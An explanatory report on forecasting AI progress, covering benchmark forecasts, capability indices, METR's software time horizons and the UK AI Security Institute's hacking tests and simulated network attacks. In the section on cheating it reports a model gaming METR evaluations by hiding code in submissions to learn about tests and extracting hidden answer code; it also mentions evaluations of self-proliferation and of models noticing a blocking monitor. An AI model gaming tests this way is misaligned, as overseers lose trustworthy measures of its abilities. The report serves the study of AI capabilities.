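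The FrontierMath forecast is hard to reconcile with the AI Digest survey. The survey's median respondent had correctly predicted 40% for the end of 2025. Months later, Todd and most of the panel expected less than 40% even for the end of 2026. The two groups' forecasts for the same benchmark, made in the same year, differed by more than a year of progress, so the forecast depends heavily on who is asked.

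Todd gives two explanations for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend, so he often chose a number halfway between. Second, he misjudged low scores. On an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer. Someone who sees the first rise as a gain of two points will expect the same improvement to raise a score of 10% only to 12%.

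AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

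The best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, because events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as it predicted.

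Todd chose which forecasts to review, and some of his own early numbers were informal, so his ranking of the groups is rough. But in the tournament, which fixed its questions in advance, experts also underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

### Forecasts for Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability tests

Most of these forecasts concern general benchmarks, but Google DeepMind commissioned some about dangerous abilities to go with a set of tests it published in 2024. The tests covered hacking, persuasion, self-proliferation (a system getting the money and infrastructure to keep itself running) and self-reasoning (a system working out facts about its own situation, for example, that a monitor is blocking its output).

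Phuong, who worked on the tests, described the forecasts in a 2024 talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*. In late 2023, superforecasters had estimated when the best models would reach certain critical levels of ability. For some levels they gave dates of 2025 or 2027, timelines that Phuong called quite short. A year earlier, superforecasters in the tournament had considered much milder progress unlikely.

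Later results make the short dates look reasonable, though the evidence is indirect. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first succeeded in 2025 at expert-level hacking tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. In 2023 the best models could do only tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. The success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. However, AISI used different tasks from DeepMind's, and a model that reaches expert level on an exercise has not necessarily reached a level that DeepMind would call critical.

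DeepMind's own tests could not have settled this either. Phuong said that the tests were well below the level that would justify drastic action, and that harder ones were needed. Scores on most of them had risen by 10–20% in the two or three months between two versions of Gemini, DeepMind's model, so the easier tests would soon stop being useful.

Phuong also described an attempt to make forecasts from failed tests. The researchers measured, in bits, how much help a model needed to finish a task. They could split the task into smaller parts, have a person pick the best of several actions that the model proposed, or show the model a human solution and record the probability it assigned to each step. A person who picks one action out of eight, for example, supplies three bits. A model that needs 40 bits of help one year and 20 the next is getting closer to finishing the task alone, although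 it fails both times. The researchers hoped to plot this number over time and estimate when it would reach zero.

### From release date to benchmark score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted the best scores on three of the same benchmarks using fitted curves, rather than people's judgment as in the forecasts above. It was published early enough to compare its predictions with those from the AI Digest survey.

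Their method has two steps. The first predicts general ability from the release date. As a measure of general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. The site converts these votes into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Pimpale and colleagues took only the models that had the highest rating when they came out and fitted a straight line:

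rating = c · date + d

The second step predicts the benchmark score from the rating. Here they used all the models they had tested, on the assumption that the relation is the same for weak and strong ones, and fitted an S-curve:

score = σ(e · rating + f), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

(The e inside the brackets is a fitted slope, while the e in the definition of σ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) To forecast a score for January 2026, they put that date into the first formula and the resulting rating into the second.

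Substituting one formula into the other gives an S-curve as a function of date, which is the form a forecaster would fit in a single step. Fitting in two steps can use more data. Few models have ever held the top score on a given hacking benchmark, but many have a chatbot rating, and weaker models can help fit the second curve.

To see whether this helped, the researchers sorted 38 older models by release date into four groups. They fitted the curves to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. For the best models of each period, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points with the two-step method and 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. A different measure of general ability, calculated from many benchmark scores, had a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but too few of the newest models had the necessary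 scores. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the results showed little about forecasts a year ahead.

For the real forecasts, they distinguished between a model in a simple set-up, with a few basic tools, and the best published result, for which other teams had often spent a lot of effort on prompts and software. The difference was large: Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple set-up and 62% in the best public one. The results can now be compared with the survey:

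| Benchmark | Curve, simple set-up | Curve, best published | Survey median | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the forecasts from the curve and from people were almost the same, and they were wrong in the same way. On RE-Bench, the people's forecast was much closer. The curve was at a disadvantage there because its data came from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, which had not put much effort into getting the best performance out of the models. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this might have made the estimate too low.

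The forecasters expected models to match the human expert's score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models passed that score about a year before the central date, within the interval. But an interval of nearly eight years is too wide for a developer or government to plan around.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A fitted curve for a single benchmark stops being useful at saturation, when the best models all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided this by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability index. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

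score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2.2 and α = 4, GPT-4o (C = 1.77) would score about 15% and GPT-5 (C = 2.65) would score about 86%.

The researchers estimated C, D and α from 1,324 scores alone, which came from 179 models. A computer searched for the values that came closest to reproducing all the scores. No model had a score on every test. But if models A and B both have scores on one test, and B and C both have scores on a harder one, the fit can place A and C on the same scale even though they share no test. This makes it possible to compare a 2023 model that scores zero on FrontierMath with a 2025 model that gets everything right on the easy tests.

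The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all of these values and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

The formula does not use dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's rise is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released within six months of each other. Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

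To give such numbers a meaning, the researchers related them to time horizons at a 50% success rate. For models with both measurements, they found

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 C − 4.58)

This gives about 4 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. An increase of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year, a doubling every 4 months. (The paper's main text gives about 5, but its footnote has this calculation.) The relation fits well, with an R² of 0.85, but because it is exponential, small errors in C produce large errors in the time horizon. An error of 0.2 units, roughly the spread among the ten best models at the time, doubles or halves the estimate.

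Models with the same score on a capability index can also have different strengths. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their index scores would predict and worse on a test of recognising places in photographs, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A model could therefore be much better at hacking than its index score would suggest.

Ho and colleagues tested the index as a forecasting tool by using only the data available in September 2024 and extending the trend from there. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They deliberately chose the hardest time to forecast from, just as OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Every model that later set a new high score in their data was a reasoning model.

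With more data, the break looks larger. Epoch AI now publishes the index on a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, so one of the old units is about 24 points. Using data up to August 2026, Epoch found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the models before them. Extending the older trend to June 2026 gives about 144 points, but the best model that month, Claude Fable 5, had 162. At the old rate, closing that gap would have taken almost three years.

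The newer trend line has held so far. By mid-August 2026, no model had scored higher than Claude Fable 5, so the top score was about two points below the line but within the 90% interval. The line projects a top score of 170 points at the end of 2026, with an interval from 166 to 176.

### Why some trends broke

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three of four measures of ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on each measure and checked them against later data. On the capability index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, one straight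 line fitted the whole period best.

Epoch's explanation is that developers had started to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens what succeeds. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. WeirdML also involves programming, but it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not trained for those conditions. The explanation is plausible but not well tested, because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. That is too little to be confident that its trend did not change.

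If Epoch is right, the trend for a dangerous ability is most likely to break where success is easy to check automatically. Hacking exercises like those in Cybench are a clear example, because the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't. Scores on Cybench were higher than both the curve and the survey predicted.

Where a benchmark sits on the S-curve also affects how large an error a break in the trend causes in the forecast. The best-published curve predicted 66% on Cybench and the result was 82%, so the odds of success were about 2.3 times as high as expected. The same change in odds would have raised the SWE-bench Verified forecast of 87% by only seven points, to 94%, and a forecast of 2% to less than 5%. A forecast near either end of the scale can therefore look accurate even if the forecaster badly misjudged the rate of progress. But this does not explain why the SWE-bench Verified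 result was below the forecast. One possible reason is that the best public set-ups already used extra computing power to try several solutions, so the trend included some of the benefit that reasoning models later brought to other benchmarks.

The survey's respondents also had information that was too recent to have much effect on the curves. Many of them knew the first results of o3, OpenAI's second major reasoning model, which had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and some argued that the training used for reasoning models would suit RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues also knew about reasoning models and warned that their forecasts might be too conservative as a result. But almost all the models in their data were older, and their formula could not account for a change that had only just begun.

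Ho and colleagues simulated worlds in which progress suddenly doubled in speed and found that they could usually detect the change within two or three months using the index. However, the same method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated worlds where nothing had changed. When they applied it to the real data, they found an acceleration beginning in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model came out. They estimated that progress had become 1.95 times as fast, slightly below their threshold of 2 for raising an alarm.

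## The length of software tasks AI can finish

METR measures AI ability in human working time, which people can understand without knowing the scale of a capability index. It estimates each model's time horizon from direct tests and fits a line through the results to make forecasts. Those forecasts can be wrong if the tests mismeasure the models or if the trend changes.

### From human hours to a doubling time

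METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning and hacking. Another 66 are very short software tasks, and the remaining five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the results.

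METR first finds out how long the tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, METR treats it as a two-hour task. These people start without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less. When METR has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.

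METR then gives the model tools, adjusts the set-up on a small separate group of tasks, and runs the model on each task in the main suite, typically six to eight times. It fits an S-curve to the passes and failures, with the logarithm of the human time on the horizontal axis:

probability of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. In other words, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. Suppose that h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The model has even odds on a one-hour task, odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on a four-hour task, and odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a 15-minute task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. In general,

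80% time horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart when a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Saying that this model "can do 12-hour tasks" therefore means that it is estimated to succeed at about half of them.

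People often misread the measure in other ways too. A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model also doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. When METR first measured GPT-5, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

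The last step is to plot the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fit a straight line through the models that were the best available when they were released. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon has a constant doubling time.

### The doubling time gets shorter

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, although progress might have sped up in 2024. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

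In January 2026 METR revised the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Then it estimated the horizons of 14 models again. Later estimates for newer models use harder tasks still:

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months |
| January 2026, old tasks | since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) |
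| January 2026, revised tasks | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026, revised tasks | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026, with longer tasks | recent models | about 3.6 months |

The November figure comes from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites The Information.

Part of the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days came from changes to the tasks rather than faster progress. On the revised tasks, the measured horizons of two older models, both versions of GPT-4, fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days for the new estimate and 129 to 211 days for the old one, so the two estimates are compatible.

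The estimated doubling time depends even more on the starting date than on the choice of tasks. With the revised tasks, it is 131 days for models since 2023 but 89 days for models since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019 it is still 196 days, partly because METR could not easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and had to reuse their old estimates. A forecaster in January 2026 could have picked any of these numbers, and the longest is more than twice the shortest.

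### A backtest

How would a forecast from early 2025 have done? The best model in METR's data at the end of February 2025 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes on the revised tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later. The two obvious forecasts for it are:

60 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 146 minutes, with a seven-month doubling time

60 × 2^(9/4) ≈ 285 minutes, with a four-month doubling time

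METR measured 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. The faster trend was close, but the slower one, METR's headline figure at the time, gave less than half the measured value. GPT-5, released in between, had also exceeded both trends. It came out after about five and a half months, when the slower trend gives 103 minutes and the faster one 156, and METR measured 214.

If a developer had decided in February 2025 to have new precautions ready for models with a five-hour horizon, it would have planned for the summer of 2026. Going from one hour to five takes 2.3 doublings, which at seven months each is a little over 16 months. Claude Opus 4.5 passed five hours in November 2025, about seven months earlier than the developer would have planned for.

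This backtest is less decisive than it looks. On the tasks METR was using when Opus 4.5 came out, the model's horizon was 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 that includes both forecasts. The seven-month forecast fell outside the interval only with the longer tasks of the January revision. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but taking a full 20% off 320 minutes leaves 256, still much nearer to the faster forecast. The implied doubling time also depends on which two models are compared. It is 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, but about six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5.

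Some people expected faster progress than occurred. ryan_greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, the best model that month, fell far short of that.

The next forecast erred in the opposite direction, and the error became clear sooner. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the best horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Faisal reports that by November the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6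 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A year after Opus 4.5, a seven-month doubling time gives a task length of about 18 hours, and the 131-day doubling time gives about 37. If a working week means 40 hours, the revised trend was close again. But this check is much rougher than the first, because METR's November tasks differ from the January ones and the human times for the November tasks are mostly estimates.

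### Tasks, timings and the fitted curve

METR's researchers consider the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. There are few long tasks, so a handful of them can change a model's horizon a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. This may be because Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimisation problems, such as those in RE-Bench. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and simple checks gave no sign that it had memorised the answers.

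*How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions about AI timelines from "just 14 samples", and cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of a poor fit. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours and on none that take two to four. A smooth curve fits such a sudden drop badly, so it put the model's 50% success point at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on more than half of the slightly longer tasks. The long tasks added in the January revision reduced this problem. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

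The human times are uncertain as well, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks. Its analysis suggests that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of the true value, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose times are too high, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

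There is also an argument that the human times are too low, because METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who gave up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

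An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler estimates that one plausible kind of systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a 131-day doubling time, that changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. An error that grows with task length is more serious, because the horizons of newer models depend on longer tasks. For instance, if METR's stronger experts did the harder tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the slope would be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

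The way METR fits the curve matters more as models approach the suite's longest tasks. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which METR's researchers concluded was a mistake. The penalty made all the curves slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon for strong models by up to 20% and lowered the 80% horizon for models generally.

Under the corrected curve, failing a very short task can still raise a model's 50% horizon. The curve assigns near-certain success to such tasks, but even strong models sometimes fail one. The fit can accommodate that failure only by becoming shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR's researchers changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80%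 horizon rose, as expected, and almost doubled. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

These corrections overlap, so one can't simply multiply them together. For Opus 4.6, several methods that adjust for noisy times give a 50% horizon of about seven to eight hours on the full suite and a little over five on the private tasks, compared with the published 12 hours. The full-suite figures fall within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the private-task figures are near its lower end.

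### Cheating, and models too strong for the suite

A model can also pass a task by cheating. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had run in the same set-up. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

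METR found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how evaluators treated the runs in which it cheated. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves eight, passes six by cheating and fails six. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if the evaluators drop those runs. Its 50% horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure, and longer under the other two rules. None of the three is obviously right, because a model that finds a shortcut may or may not have been able to solve the task honestly. The more often a model cheats, the less reliable its horizon is as a measure of its ability. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

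Saturation is a more ordinary problem, which the time horizon was meant to postpone by covering tasks that take from seconds to many hours. Cotra noted that Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and solved four of them reliably. So few failures gave little evidence of where its limit was. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had not yet published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, though its general explanation for such gaps is limited capacity.

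If a government had set a 40-hour horizon as its warning threshold, it could not have used the January suite to tell whether a model had reached that threshold. It would have had to extend the fitted curve past the suite's longest task, so even its estimate for an existing model would have been an extrapolation.

The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, and METR's November suite has them, but they are slow and expensive to make, and hardly anyone can be paid to do a month-long task several times over. A deeper difficulty, which METR points out in a review of possible measures of agents' ability, is that comparisons with human effort can stop giving a finite number once agents beat people at every level of spending. One measure that still works then is relative cost. If an agent produces for $20 a result that costs $2,000 in human labour, the ratio is 100, and it can keep rising after agents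 overtake people. The same review mentions that AISI caps token budgets in its hacking tests, which keeps success rates low enough for a time horizon to exist.

In a related proposal, *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* suggests recording several properties of each task instead of relying on human time alone. One of these is the combined cost of people and AI completing the task together. People increasingly do long tasks with AI's help, so this cost may be easier to measure than the time someone would take without AI.

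### Tasks that need judgment

Critics object more to the kind of task METR uses than to how well it measures performance on those tasks. The tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, which also make them suitable for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to check. If developers train models on the sort of work in the suite, horizons on the suite may grow faster than general ability.

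Horizons vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original software tasks, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which METR's own researchers considered closer to real work, and argues that this should have been the main result. Those models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the 30% is out of date, but the difference between tidy and messy tasks is a reason not to apply a horizon directly to a job.

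If forecasters knew which property of a task makes it easy for AI, they could adjust for it. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for such a property in METR's records of agents at work and found little or no support for any of the explanations it tested. Its author mostly attributes this to the limits of the data and method, but also came to think that simple, measurable properties may not explain which tasks are easy for AI.

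METR has since begun to test judgment directly. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used only five tasks, including one on the quality of conceptual arguments. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cover public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research, and they add in the full title that these abilities are "getting harder to measure".

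In one of the November tasks, models had to design a new AI evaluation for METR, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Press accounts agree that models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, but differ on the evaluation designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal also says that none was good enough to use, but adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

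A rise from clearly below the bar to borderline within a year suggests that judgment is improving along with performance on checkable tasks, though from a lower starting point. A flat failure would have suggested that the trend on checkable tasks has little to do with judgment. There are too few judgment tasks to fit a doubling time to the improvement. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study, "and especially to quantify".

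Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons than extrapolation does. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts OpenAI's figure at about 16 minutes, after an adjustment, and Google's at nine minutes.

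A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as they do on METR's tasks, they would lag METR's by about a year and a half. That would be a serious error in a forecast of when AI can replace researchers, but the forecast event would still happen fairly soon. However, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the extrapolations. If this continued, the lag would keep growing.

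Naam's comparison has weaknesses. The long horizons are converted from a capability index rather than measured by METR on these models, and the conversion magnifies small errors. Employees also choose which tasks to give to AI, and some of those tasks may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Four months is a short time over which to compare growth rates. Still, according to Faisal, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original suite, so there is little doubt about at least the direction of the difference.

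### Open-world evaluations

Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Kapoor and several co-authors favour going further, with what they call open-world evaluations. An agent attempts a long, messy task in real surroundings, and researchers study a few attempts closely instead of scoring hundreds by computer.

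*Benchmarking Real Work* argues that HCAST contains too few tasks that are hard to grade and may therefore overstate ability on long projects. A task gets into an automatically scored suite only if someone can specify it precisely and write a program to check the result, which leaves out much of what makes real work hard, such as finding out what a client wants or noticing that the original plan was a mistake.

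A task suite can also understate ability. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler, or converted a large game to run on another system, projects that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. Because these projects had very precise specifications, they show only that agents can largely finish some month-long tasks, but for a dangerous ability one such project may be enough.

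Researchers can also read the record of an attempt to see whether the agent cheated, gave up at a log-in page or misunderstood the problem from the start, which a pass rate does not show. These failures have different implications for the next model. A developer might fix the log-in problem in an afternoon, but there may be no known way to fix the misunderstanding.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its capability index.

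But open-world evaluations are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Real-world conditions change between one model and the next, and judges may disagree. A few detailed cases can show that an ability exists or explain why an agent failed, but they don't provide a trend to extrapolate. *Benchmarking Real Work* suggests a compromise in which engineers save a copy of a project before they start a task, then use their finished work to help grade an agent's attempt at the same task. Someone who has just done the task can judge the attempt far more quickly than an outsider, which might make it practical to collect enough messy tasks to measure a trend.

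## Hacking ability: the UK AI Security Institute's trend and tests

Time horizons can also track a dangerous ability directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates them for hacking and also has models attack simulated company networks. Its results can therefore be used to compare extrapolation and testing on the same ability over the same period. The UK government founded AISI in 2023, partly so that the country would not be "caught off guard" by AI progress.

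### A trend from short hacking tasks

AISI's main suite has 96 short tasks, each of which requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty, based on the experience a person would typically need. Of the 70 tasks AISI uses for comparisons with older models, 18 require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten.

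AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate an 80% time horizon, much as METR does for software. Each model gets 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps this limit deliberately low so that results are comparable over time, and says the results understate what the best models can do.

AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The new figure seemed solid because leaving out any single model changed it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI got 4.2 months when it applied the same 80% standard to METR's software results.

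Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it does not treat its fitted curve as a prediction. The two models came from different companies, so the jump was not the result of one developer's methods. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also draws this conclusion from AISI's results.

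Neither check on the 4.7-month figure could have predicted this. Leaving out one old model shows whether the fitted line depends on that model, but not whether the next model will be on the line. The agreement with METR showed that hacking and software had improved at similar rates in the past. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's data, the doubling time for software fell only from 4.2 months to 4. Hacking may have jumped more than software, or METR's tasks may have been too short to measure the full improvement, since METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

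### Attacks on simulated networks

The short tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many computers. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute first adapted public hacking puzzles but found them too simple and unrealistic, with little to represent defenders' monitoring. The institute therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through from beginning to end.

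One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could get in from outside. The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first results from April 2026. On expert-level short tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower. By May AISI had tested a later version of the same model, which did better on both ranges:

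| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | never completed (average 16 of 32 steps) | never completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts (average 22 steps) | never completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | never completed |

The average number of steps gives credit for incomplete attacks, but it doesn't show how the improvement came about. Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete attempts took up 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18. When Mythos Preview failed, it got hardly any further than Opus 4.6 did on average. It did better overall because it sometimes got past whatever had stopped the older model and then completed the attack. Someone who extended the trend in average steps would have expected models to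 approach step 32 gradually.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer attempts out of ten in about 27% of such tests, and six or more in about 26%. The rise from three to six could therefore be chance. But the later version also solved Cooling Tower, a range that no model had solved before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

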